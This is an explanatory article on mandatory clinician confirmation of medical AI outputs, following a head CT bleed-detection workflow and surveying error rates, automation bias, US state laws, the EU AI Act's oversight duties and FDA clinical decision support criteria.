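# Mandatory clinician confirmation of medical AI outputs: interface design, labelling and liability

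## What clinician confirmation is and where it happens

Clinician confirmation is the step in which a licensed clinician accepts, changes or rejects an AI system's output before it affects a patient's care. It is mandatory when a law, the device's authorisation or a setting in the hospital's software requires it before anyone acts on the output. It could apply to many products. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

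Many of these products are clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a ranked list of treatments, or a mark beside a suspicious scan. What a clinician has to do with the output depends heavily on the device's intended use, the manufacturer's stated purpose for it, including who uses it and what part it plays in the decision. The same algorithm can have more than one intended use. Software that detects bleeding in the head may assist the radiologist during the reading or only help put urgent scans first, as *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) points out.

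### One head CT, from scanner to treatment

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has hit her head in a fall. The emergency department orders a CT scan without contrast, the usual first test for bleeding inside the skull. A bleed may require surgery. In a patient with a suspected stroke, the absence of a bleed helps doctors decide whether they can give thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots.

The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, which passes a copy to the AI. Suppose the hospital uses Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, which FDA (2023) cleared to help prioritise scans with signs of four kinds of bleeding. If its neural network detects one of the four, the software notifies the radiologists' worklist system so that the scan can move up. In the manufacturer's bench test on 277 positive scans, this took about 82 seconds.

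A hospital could require confirmation this early by having someone accept the flag before the scan moves up the queue. This would record who accepted it and when. But it would also use up some of the time the flag is meant to save, and in the FDA-cleared workflow, the notification goes straight to the worklist system.

Products differ in what they then show the radiologist. Annalise flags the whole scan, so the radiologist learns that the software suspects a bleed but not where. InferRead CT Stroke.AI, the older product with which the FDA compared Annalise, marks the case in the list and offers a preview. The preview is not for primary diagnosis, and a radiologist must still review the case in the standard way, according to a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy on device regulation. A third product, NeuroICH, sends an alert and a non-diagnostic image to a specialist's phone, according to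 Innolitics. The natural requirement here is that the specialist acknowledge the alert by tapping to dismiss it, but this would record only when the alert was delivered and opened, with no finding about the patient's brain.

Next the radiologist opens the full scan and reads it. The FDA's clearance does not allow Annalise's results to be used alone for clinical decisions, or to be used to rule out a bleed, so the radiologist must read the scan whether or not a flag appeared. Afterwards, the radiologist could be prompted on screen to enter whether they agree with the software. The record would then contain the AI's output, the radiologist's answer and the time of each. If the radiologist had to enter a finding before seeing the flag, the record would also contain a judgment that the flag could not have influenced.

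The radiologist then writes and signs the report. The signature confirms the report directly and the AI's flag only by implication. A report of "acute subdural haematoma" agrees with the flag and "no haemorrhage" overrules it, but the radiologist can write either without mentioning the software. To find out later whether the AI was right and whether the radiologist followed it, someone has to compare the report with a stored copy of the flag, if the hospital kept one.

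In the last step, a neurosurgeon or emergency physician decides on surgery, a change of medication or observation, and enters an order. A rule could also require confirmation here, but by this time the treating doctor is relying mostly on a colleague's report, and the AI output came two steps earlier. Phone alerts disrupt this sequence because they can reach the specialist before the radiologist has reported anything.

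When the software detects nothing on a scan, no flag appears, the scan keeps its priority, and clinicians have nothing to accept or reject. Anyone drafting a rule that requires clinicians to confirm "AI outputs" has to decide whether the absence of a flag counts as an output.

### Seeing, approving and judging

Rules and product descriptions tend to use "review" for three different acts. A clinician may see an output, or approve it by letting it stand. Independent review goes further than approval, because the clinician forms a judgment from the patient's data and the stated basis of the output.

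Seeing the AI's output, approving it and judging the scan independently often don't happen together. A radiologist can see the flag, scroll through the scan in a few seconds and click "agree" with hardly any judgment. Another can ignore the worklist marker, read the whole scan and find the bleed unaided, making an independent judgment without approving anything. A third reads just as carefully, decides that the bright spot is a harmless calcification, and rejects the flag.

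Systems record a timestamp when a clinician opens an alert and a click or signature when the clinician approves an output. They record almost nothing about the clinician's judgment, since the same click can follow five minutes of reading or five seconds. The time between opening a scan and signing the report is only weak evidence of judgment, because an easy normal scan is also quick to read.

Radiologists are better placed than many other clinicians to judge an AI output for themselves, because the images are already on the screen. A clinician given a risk score computed from dozens of laboratory values may have much less to go on. In its guidance on clinical decision support, FDA (2026) accordingly asks whether the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and doubts that clinicians have time to do so in a critical, time-sensitive task.

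The difference between approving and judging matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. The FDA guidance distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. On the head CT, it would be a commission error to report that calcification as blood because the software had flagged the scan, and an omission error to miss a bleed a few millimetres wide because the software had not flagged it.

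### Permitted, required or waived

A legal rule can permit, require or waive clinician confirmation. If the rule permits it, the clinician may check the output, use it or ignore it, and no later step depends on a response. If the rule requires it, nobody may act on the output until a clinician has dealt with it. If the rule waives it, the output takes effect without a clinician reviewing each case, which makes the system an autonomous AI.

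Regulators increasingly describe these positions as ranges on a scale. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is for discussion only and has no force as guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one axis of the paper's risk scheme runs from information that does not direct any action, through information that points towards a particular action, to supervised action and then fully autonomous action. The other axis is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output. Risk generally rises along both axes, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

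A single product can have some effects that require a clinician's confirmation and others that don't. Annalise's flag can reorder the worklist before any clinician has looked at the scan. A radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, so the product is not autonomous in the sense used here. The FDA's summary stresses that the software never lowers a scan's existing priority. That is true of the label attached to each scan, but when a falsely flagged scan moves up the queue, the patients it overtakes wait longer.

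A requirement for clinician confirmation can come from law, authorisation or a software setting, and these may differ. A manufacturer may state that a physician reviews every study while the hospital's software has no step that enforces this. Conversely, some hospitals make doctors click through a confirmation box that no law requires.

### Four rates from one table

How much a clinician has to correct when confirming AI outputs depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether it misses findings or raises false alarms. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested RAPID ICH, a commercial bleed detector, on 844 consecutive emergency head CTs at a Danish hospital. Two senior neuroradiologists, unaware of the software's results, determined which scans actually contained a bleed.

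| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 55 | 203 | 258 |
| Software did not flag it | 8 | 578 | 586 |
| Total | 63 | 781 | 844 |

All four rates come from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the software flags: 55 of 63, or 87.3%.
- Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves unflagged: 578 of 781, or 74.0%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its positive findings that are wrong: 203 of 258, or 78.7%.
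- The false omission rate is the share of its negative findings that are wrong: 8 of 586, or 1.4%.

Manufacturers usually quote sensitivity and specificity, the shares of scans with and without a bleed that the software classifies correctly. A radiologist confirming an output knows whether the software flagged the scan and has to decide whether there is a bleed, so the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are false) and the false omission rate (the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed) are more relevant to her. In this hospital, nearly four in five flags were false, mostly because of thickened membranes, calcifications and the traces of surgery or tumours. About one in 73 unflagged scans contained a bleed, generally a small one of up to about 6 mm.

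These figures come from version 1.0 of the software, tested on 2021 scans from a single scanner. The manufacturer reports far better figures for version 3.0 (96.8% sensitivity and 100% specificity), so the table is not a reliable guide to the current product. Human readers also raise false alarms. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans without seeing the AI's results found 60 of the 63 bleeds but also reported 72 that were not there, a false discovery rate of about 55%.

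Clinicians confirming the output of other detectors can face a different mix of correct and false flags. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis*, a study of Viz.ai's tool on 4,203 consecutive scans in Florida, found a sensitivity of 85%, slightly below the Danish figure, but a specificity of 98%, and 81% of the tool's flags were correct. The comparison is rough because the two studies set the truth differently, with the Florida study taking the radiologist's own impression as correct.

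The mix of patients matters as much as the software. Write *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for the share of scans with a bleed. Then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-Sp)(1-p)}{(1-Sp)(1-p) + Se \cdot p}$$

In the Danish scans *p* was 7.5%, but Antulov and colleagues note that it was 52% in two earlier validation studies of RAPID ICH. If *p* is 52% and sensitivity and specificity stay at the Danish values, the false discovery rate drops from 79% to about 22%, while the false omission rate climbs from 1.4% to about 16%. A hospital therefore needs rates from patients like its own to know how often the outputs its clinicians are asked to confirm will be wrong.

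Someone also chooses the threshold at which the software flags a scan, before any radiologist sees a case. For one type of bleed on thin-slice scans, the FDA summary for Annalise lists a low threshold with 91.4% sensitivity and 86.7% specificity, and a higher one with 86.5% sensitivity and 96.9% specificity. The higher threshold misses more bleeds but produces fewer false flags.

### From single flags to whole reports

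The products described so far answer one question with a yes-or-no flag, but newer ones supply much of the report that the radiologist signs. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The product has no FDA clearance. The hospital's reporting system can turn its list of findings into a draft report. The company says the physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

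In the United States, drafting tools that use generative AI (models that compose new text) were not yet on the market. The Congressional Research Service could identify no authorised generative device as of June 2026. But the FDA had begun granting such tools Breakthrough Device designation, which is meant to speed up development and review and does not permit sale. Mondaq lists designations for Cognita's chest X-ray model in March and Aidoc's First Read in June. Harrison.ai received one in November for software that drafts reports from the current image, earlier images and the patient's history, for a radiologist to edit and approve.

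The attraction of a draft is the time it could save. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), cites a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. It also cites an internal validation on 14 kinds of urgent or otherwise actionable finding, in which the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Both figures are the developer's own. The first is hard to interpret here because it combines time saved on typing with time saved on looking at the image, and these have very different implications for independent judgment.

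When a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report, one signature covers dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong. The hospital can see every edit by comparing the draft with the final text, but the comparison doesn't show whether she checked an unedited sentence against the image or only skimmed it. Aidoc (2026), in announcing its own product, named automation bias among the known risks of generative reporting, where "every sentence carries clinical and legal weight".

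Confirmation also differs depending on whether the radiologist or the software analysed the image first. The FDA guidance describes software that takes a radiologist's own findings and proposes a summary with a diagnosis, which a clinician then reviews, revises and finalises. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software, but if the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under FDA oversight. A radiologist who supplied the findings has already formed a judgment and is checking how the software phrased it, whereas one who reviews the software's findings may first see them in the draft. The triage software in the head CT case did not flag a small bleed, but a drafting tool that misses one can write "no acute haemorrhage", which becomes the radiologist's own statement once she signs.

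## Laws that require a clinician to review AI output

Whether a radiologist has a legal duty to check an AI-drafted sentence before she signs it depends on where she works. Laws on clinician review differ in who owes the duty, which outputs it covers, what act satisfies it, when that act must happen and what the sanction is. They are usually clear about who owes the duty but vague about timing. Few require a clinician to confirm each output before anyone acts on it. The broadest laws, in California and the European Union, mostly require that a clinician be able to disagree with the software.

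### Texas: reviewing the record

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, a statute on electronic health records in force since 1 September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law prohibits the particular use. They must also review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the medical records standards of the Texas Medical Board, which licenses physicians. This review requirement fits AI-drafted reports fairly well. A separate subsection requires disclosure to patients.

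The duty to review falls on the individual practitioner, not on the hospital or the software company, and it covers "records". A draft head CT report that goes into the patient's file is plainly a record created with AI. The flag that moves a scan up the worklist is less clearly one, because it may leave nothing in the patient's chart and is not itself a diagnosis. A radiologist could reasonably conclude that the statute doesn't cover the flag. When the software misses a bleed and raises no flag, there may be no record to review.

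The Texas statute leaves the content of the review to the Texas Medical Board. Under an earlier version of the bill, the practitioner "shall review" the records to ensure that the data was accurate and properly managed. The enacted text replaces that stated purpose with a reference to the Board's standards. The Board's *Medical Records* rule, as it stood in March 2025, required a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each encounter, and current and accurate patient information in any pre-populated fields.

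This standard governs what the record contains and has little to do with how the physician reached her conclusion. She can hardly know that "no acute haemorrhage" is accurate without looking at the scan, so a strict regulator could infer a duty of independent review from the accuracy requirement. But a physician who reads the draft for obvious mistakes and signs it has also reviewed the record in the ordinary sense.

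The redrafting also made review a condition of the permission to use AI, where it had been a plain duty. The enacted section does not separately forbid diagnostic use without review. To punish a practitioner who skipped the review, the state would have to argue that she used AI outside the permission and so violated the chapter. That argument would probably succeed, since otherwise the conditions would have no effect.

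There is no deadline for the review either. "Contemporaneous" describes only when the physician must document the encounter. If a neurosurgeon operated based on an unreviewed draft and the radiologist reviewed it an hour later, the radiologist could argue that she had complied.

The Texas attorney general can seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. A $250,000 tier applies to the use of protected health information for financial gain. After three or more violations, the licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence. But it would be difficult to prove that a practitioner signed a draft without reading it. An investigator would probably need evidence such as a signature two seconds after the draft opened, or an error so obvious that anyone who read the sentence would have corrected it.

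### Colorado and Illinois: approving treatment plans

The clearest examples of mandatory confirmation come from psychotherapy. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, which the governor approved on 3 June 2026, prohibits therapists from allowing an AI system to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval". It was to take effect on 12 August 2026 if the legislature adjourned on schedule and nobody filed a referendum petition.

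Read literally, the statute's wording is odd because software has to generate a plan before anyone can review it. The sensible reading is that the plan cannot take effect until the therapist approves it, although the text does not specify when approval must happen. Approval must come from the licensed or otherwise authorised therapist. Because the statute requires review as well as approval, clicking to approve a plan without reviewing it is presumably not enough. The statute does not specify what the therapist must look at, such as the session notes or the client's history.

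Colorado has a looser rule for supporting tasks. A therapist may use AI for session notes, progress tracking, scheduling or billing if she "maintains responsibility for reviewing any outputs". This wording may let her delegate the review to an assistant, which the rule on treatment plans does not allow. The looser rule also covers far more material. Scheduling and reminders count as administrative support, so read literally, the rule makes the therapist responsible for reviewing every appointment reminder an AI system writes.

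The statute allows an AI system to take part in therapeutic communication only while the therapist, the system and the client are interacting in real time. Its definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes reviewing an interaction afterwards. This makes sense for a chatbot, because the client reads each reply at once and a therapist who reviews the transcript later can no longer stop it.

A therapist who breaks these rules violates the state's licensing law and is subject to professional discipline. The Colorado General Assembly also put some advertising rules for AI therapy products in consumer protection law, and specified that those rules do not make therapists liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer. That protection applies only to the advertising section, so it would not excuse a therapist who approved a treatment plan without reading it.

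Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, has the same "review and approval" requirement for recommendations and treatment plans. Its other rules are stricter and bar licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions and mental states. A therapist in Illinois therefore cannot make an AI conversation lawful by sitting in on it, as a therapist in Colorado can. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

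Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 903, which would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage in psychotherapy. He objected that the bill's broad definitions would harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the legislative session by the law firm Holland & Knight.

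Approving every output is also more practical in therapy than in most of medicine. A therapist may write or revise a client's treatment plan a few times a year, whereas the Danish hospital's bleed detector flagged hundreds of scans.

### California: how a duty to decide became an ability to decide

For medicine as a whole, the most instructive statute is California's AB 1979. Assembly Member Mia Bonta introduced it in February 2026 with the California Nurses Association as sponsor, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its drafts moved from a near-ban on clinical AI, through mandatory confirmation, to something considerably weaker:

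- In the version of 19 March, facilities could not use AI for any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment, as the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) summarised it. Reading a head CT requires such judgment, so the ban could have covered a bleed detector that only assists the radiologist.
- By 23 April, according to the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), the ban had given way to a pair of duties. Facilities had to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of clinical decision support, and that a professional exercised independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on it.
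- In June, "exercises" became "retains the ability to exercise". The successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show the change.
- On 2 July, the Senate deleted the rule against relying solely on the output, along with the words "reviewing and approving". It also reduced the duty to "ensure" to a duty to "take reasonable steps to ensure". The marked-up text is attached to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

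The April text would have imposed a fairly demanding form of mandatory confirmation, because it required the clinician to form a judgment as well as approve the decision. Hospitals, technology companies and business groups opposed the bill or sought amendments. One of their complaints, recorded by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, was that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. The final statute draws that distinction, imposing a light duty for AI that informs decisions and prohibiting AI that replaces them.

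The light duty falls on the health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), defines clinical decision support as an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions on diagnosis, treatment or the "timing of care". A worklist flag affects timing, so it clearly fits the definition. Leaving a scan unflagged arguably fits too, since the software has classified the scan as not urgent. California's law therefore covers triage software that the Texas statute may not cover.

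The facility must take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment whenever AI output informs a patient's care, but the statute does not list those steps. They could plausibly include giving the provider access to the original images, enough time to read them and a working option to reject the output. A hospital whose software offered only an "agree" button would probably be in breach. But a radiologist who repeatedly clicked "agree" without opening a scan would not put her hospital in breach of this duty if it had given her the time and means to review the scans and reject the output, because she would still have had the ability to exercise her judgment. Holland & Knight describe the law as ensuring that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, but that was the wording of the April version.

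Clinicians have little basis for overruling AI software if they don't know how often it is wrong. A second California law, SB 503, may help. From January 2027, it requires developers to give hospitals documentation on a system's intended uses, foreseeable risks and performance, according to Holland & Knight.

AB 1979 prohibits a facility from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. A hospital that let software issue final reports on normal head CTs, with no radiologist involved, would presumably violate this. It is unclear how involved a clinician must be for the software to no longer be acting "independently". A quick glance and a signature might be enough, and nothing in the statute rules this out.

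Enforcement also became weaker. The July text subjected licensed hospitals and clinics to specific penalties under the health facility laws. The legislature dropped these penalties from the enacted version, which it moved into the Business and Professions Code. According to the text on GovBuddy, the enacted section puts violations by physicians under the Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board and allows licensing boards to seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. The facility owes the duty, but the section's most direct sanction is against physicians. Hospitals can still face remedies under other laws, which the section preserves.

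The legislature also failed in its attempt to protect clinicians who overrule the software. AB 2575, in the version the California Legislature analysed in April, would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding or relying on an AI output. Workers could have complained to the state's labor commissioner. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and the commissioner unqualified to judge clinical standards of care. A clinician whose hospital punishes overrides could still argue under AB 1979 that the hospital has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment, though this argument is untested before a board or court.

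### Refusals of insurance cover

Lawmakers have gone further with insurers, whose software can recommend refusing to pay for care. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, report that states passed further laws in 2026 requiring human oversight of adverse determinations (decisions to refuse or reduce cover). California already required this under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, which bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make the determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. This is close to independent review, because the statute lists what the reviewer must consider. California therefore gives more detailed instructions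 to doctors who review coverage for insurers than to doctors who read scans with AI.

### The EU: what the manufacturer must build

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a bleed detector, these are normally the manufacturer and the hospital. The duties apply to high-risk systems. Medical AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software.

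Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. One example would be a radiologist who treats a missing triage flag as proof that there is no bleed. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

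Paragraph 4 is the most concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working, which for a bleed detector might mean knowing that calcifications set off false flags;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
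- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A product could meet all of these requirements without a confirmation step. Suppose a flag appears beside a scan, the manual explains the software's error rates, and the radiologist can ignore the flag or switch the software off. She can oversee the system in the sense of Article 14 without recording a response to any flag.

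Paragraph 5 imposes a duty to confirm for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The legislature evidently knew how to require human confirmation of each output but did not require it for medical AI.

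### The EU: what the hospital must do

Article 26(1) requires the hospital to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions for use. Under Article 26(2), the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A junior doctor who is not allowed to depart from the software's recommendation would not qualify, even if she were well trained, because she would lack the authority.

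Article 26(3) leaves a hospital free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight. It might ask each radiologist to respond to every flag, or make a senior radiologist responsible for the system and have her audit a sample of outputs every week. Article 26 allows either arrangement unless the instructions for use require something stricter.

Several other paragraphs concern the system as a whole. Paragraph 4 requires the hospital, if it controls the input data, to ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system, and to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. Paragraph 6 requires it to keep any automatically generated logs under its control for an appropriate period, generally at least six months. These logs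 could preserve a copy of each flag, but the Act does not require the hospital to record whether the radiologist agreed. The remaining paragraphs cover matters such as informing workers and affected people, registration by public bodies and cooperation with authorities.

Article 26 can make clinician confirmation mandatory indirectly, through the duty to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions require a radiologist to review every scan, a hospital that skips the review may breach Article 26. A competing product with different instructions might not carry the same obligation.

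Breaches of either article can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act lets each member state decide how far these fines apply to public bodies, which include most large hospitals in much of Europe.

### When the EU duties apply

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date for a separate list of high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

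The later date, August 2028, applies to most diagnostic software. But the list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage systems, so software that sorts emergency patients may have an earlier deadline.

In December 2025, as part of a revision of the medical device regulations, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission could then introduce comparable requirements through device law. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. If they do so before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 could never apply to most medical devices, and a hospital's oversight duties would depend on what the Commission wrote into device law.

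### Required, enabled or permitted

In the table, "required" means a professional must review the output or take part in the decision. "Enabled" means someone must make disagreement possible, and "permitted" means the clinician may choose whether to check the output. California and Colorado each appear more than once because their statutes set different rules for different outputs.

| | Rule and outputs covered | Who owes the duty | What satisfies it | When | Sanction |
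|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Colorado HB26-1195: treatment plans and recommendations | Therapist | Review and approval | No stated moment, presumably before use | Professional discipline |
| Required | Colorado HB26-1195: AI conversation with a client | Therapist | Taking part live | During the conversation | Professional discipline |
| Required | Illinois 2025 Act: treatment plans and recommendations | Therapist | Review and approval | No stated moment, presumably before use | Up to $10,000 per violation |
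| Required | Texas SB 1188: records created with AI in diagnostic use | Practitioner | Review consistent with Medical Board standards | No stated moment | Civil penalties; licence action after three violations |
| Required | California AB 1979: functions reserved for licensed professionals | Health facility or practice | Not letting AI perform them independently | Whenever the function takes place | Medical boards for physicians; injunctions; other existing remedies |
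| Enabled | California AB 1979: clinical decision support | Health facility or practice | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment | Whenever the output informs care | Medical boards for physicians; other existing remedies |
| Enabled | EU AI Act, Article 14: high-risk systems | Manufacturer | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Before sale, for the whole period of use | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
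| Enabled | EU AI Act, Article 26: high-risk systems | Hospital | Following the instructions; trained overseers with authority | Throughout use | Same ceiling; national rules for public bodies |
| Permitted | California AB 1979: reminders and record updates that need no professional judgment | Nobody | No act needed | Not applicable | None |
| Permitted | Colorado HB26-1195: self-help tools that do not diagnose or treat and carry a clear disclosure | Nobody | No act needed | Not applicable | None |

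## Device rules and labels that assign the final decision to the clinician

Most diagnostic AI products come with a written statement that leaves the final decision to a clinician, even where no law on clinician review applies. Manufacturers have good commercial reasons to include it, since one wording exempts the software from FDA review and another classifies it as a triage tool, which usually requires less clinical evidence than a tool that helps make the diagnosis.

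"Label" here covers the statement of intended use, the information clinicians receive about the software's data and errors, and the notice patients receive. The manufacturer may not promote the product for uses outside the intended-use statement. The statement does not bind American hospitals in the same way, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A hospital that treated a triage flag as a diagnosis would struggle to defend that decision if a patient were injured, but departing from the label would not by itself violate device law. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act would require hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions, if it ever applies to medical devices.

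### Four criteria for avoiding device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition does not need FDA clearance, and the agency does not review its label. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the Act. FDA reissued this guidance on 29 January with minor corrections to the 6 January version. It is not binding, but developers take it into account when planning.

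The Act exempts a software function only if its manufacturer intends it to do all of the following:

- work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG;
- display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
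- enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The head CT products all fail because they analyse images, however carefully a radiologist checks their output. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so software that works only from the report can still qualify. The same distinction applies to other kinds of data. A single blood glucose result is information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two, and in one of its examples, five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern.

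The software must make its recommendations to a professional, which excludes anything aimed at patients or their families. "Professional" includes nurses, pharmacists, technologists and clinical social workers. The software may offer a list of options, even a ranked one, but it may not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. For example, it may rank treatments for atrial fibrillation, but it may not use a radiologist's findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

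### What a clinician needs in order to review the basis

Only the fourth criterion, independent review, directly concerns clinician confirmation. To help developers meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, intended users and patient population. It should also list the data the software needs, explain how to obtain them, and describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data used and the clinical study findings. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected information. Developers may use other methods if these also let the clinician review the basis for the software's recommendations.

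The agency illustrates this with a hypothetical tool that does not count as a device. It lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, names the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected data were missing from the patient's record. A nephrologist could check each step against the chart.

A second hypothetical tool lists follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the written findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its label gives its purpose, users and patient population. But the FDA treats it as a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A tool that ranked depression treatments would also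 be treated as a device if it did not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking and did not identify the studies that best matched the patient.

These examples set a fairly high standard that is much easier to meet for software that applies written guidelines. A doctor can check whether a patient's kidney function falls below a stated threshold. If a neural network combines hundreds of variables into a score, the developer can describe the training data and validation results, but this doesn't give the doctor reasoning she can follow for an individual patient. The guidance applies the same standard regardless of how complex or proprietary the software is.

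The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions ineligible for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output and automation bias increases under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it comes with a complete explanation of each alert. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is also a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a similar tool that predicts future cardiovascular risk in general.

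The time limit depends on the medical task, not on the clinician's workload. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes a user who "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A family doctor who sees 30 patients in a day may have very little time to review even a non-urgent recommendation.

### One recommendation, "reviewed, revised, and finalized"

A list of options at least shows the clinician that there is a choice to make. But sometimes only one option is clinically appropriate, and developers shouldn't have to add bad alternatives to avoid regulation. Under the January guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets all the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software remains legally a device.

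The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use, and software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon. The allowance does not apply if the back pain comes from an injury that may need immediate treatment, or if the antibiotic software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

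Developers have to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and they have an interest in concluding that it is, because a single answer is easier to sell than a list. The allowance is less secure than the statutory exemption because the FDA could narrow it by revising its guidance.

In several of the examples, a professional has "reviewed, revised, and finalized" the output, or should do so. The phrase applies to a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a summary of a radiologist's findings and a list of possible diagnoses. Other examples use different wording. The back pain recommendation is for a professional to review and act on, while the risk estimate for lung transplant patients is described only as one that a professional reviews.

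"Revised" is most sensibly read to mean that the clinician must be able to change the draft, and that it remains a draft until she finalises it. A literal reading would require her to change every draft, including the correct ones. The sensible reading comes close to mandatory confirmation, but the phrase appears in descriptions of what the software is for. The guidance does not call for a software lock that holds the plan until someone approves it, or for a record of what the clinician changed.

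### Exempt because a clinician could review it

Software can thus avoid device regulation because its manufacturer intended it to enable review, although nobody checks that review takes place. It can meet this statutory criterion even if the basis for a recommendation is behind a link that no doctor ever opens.

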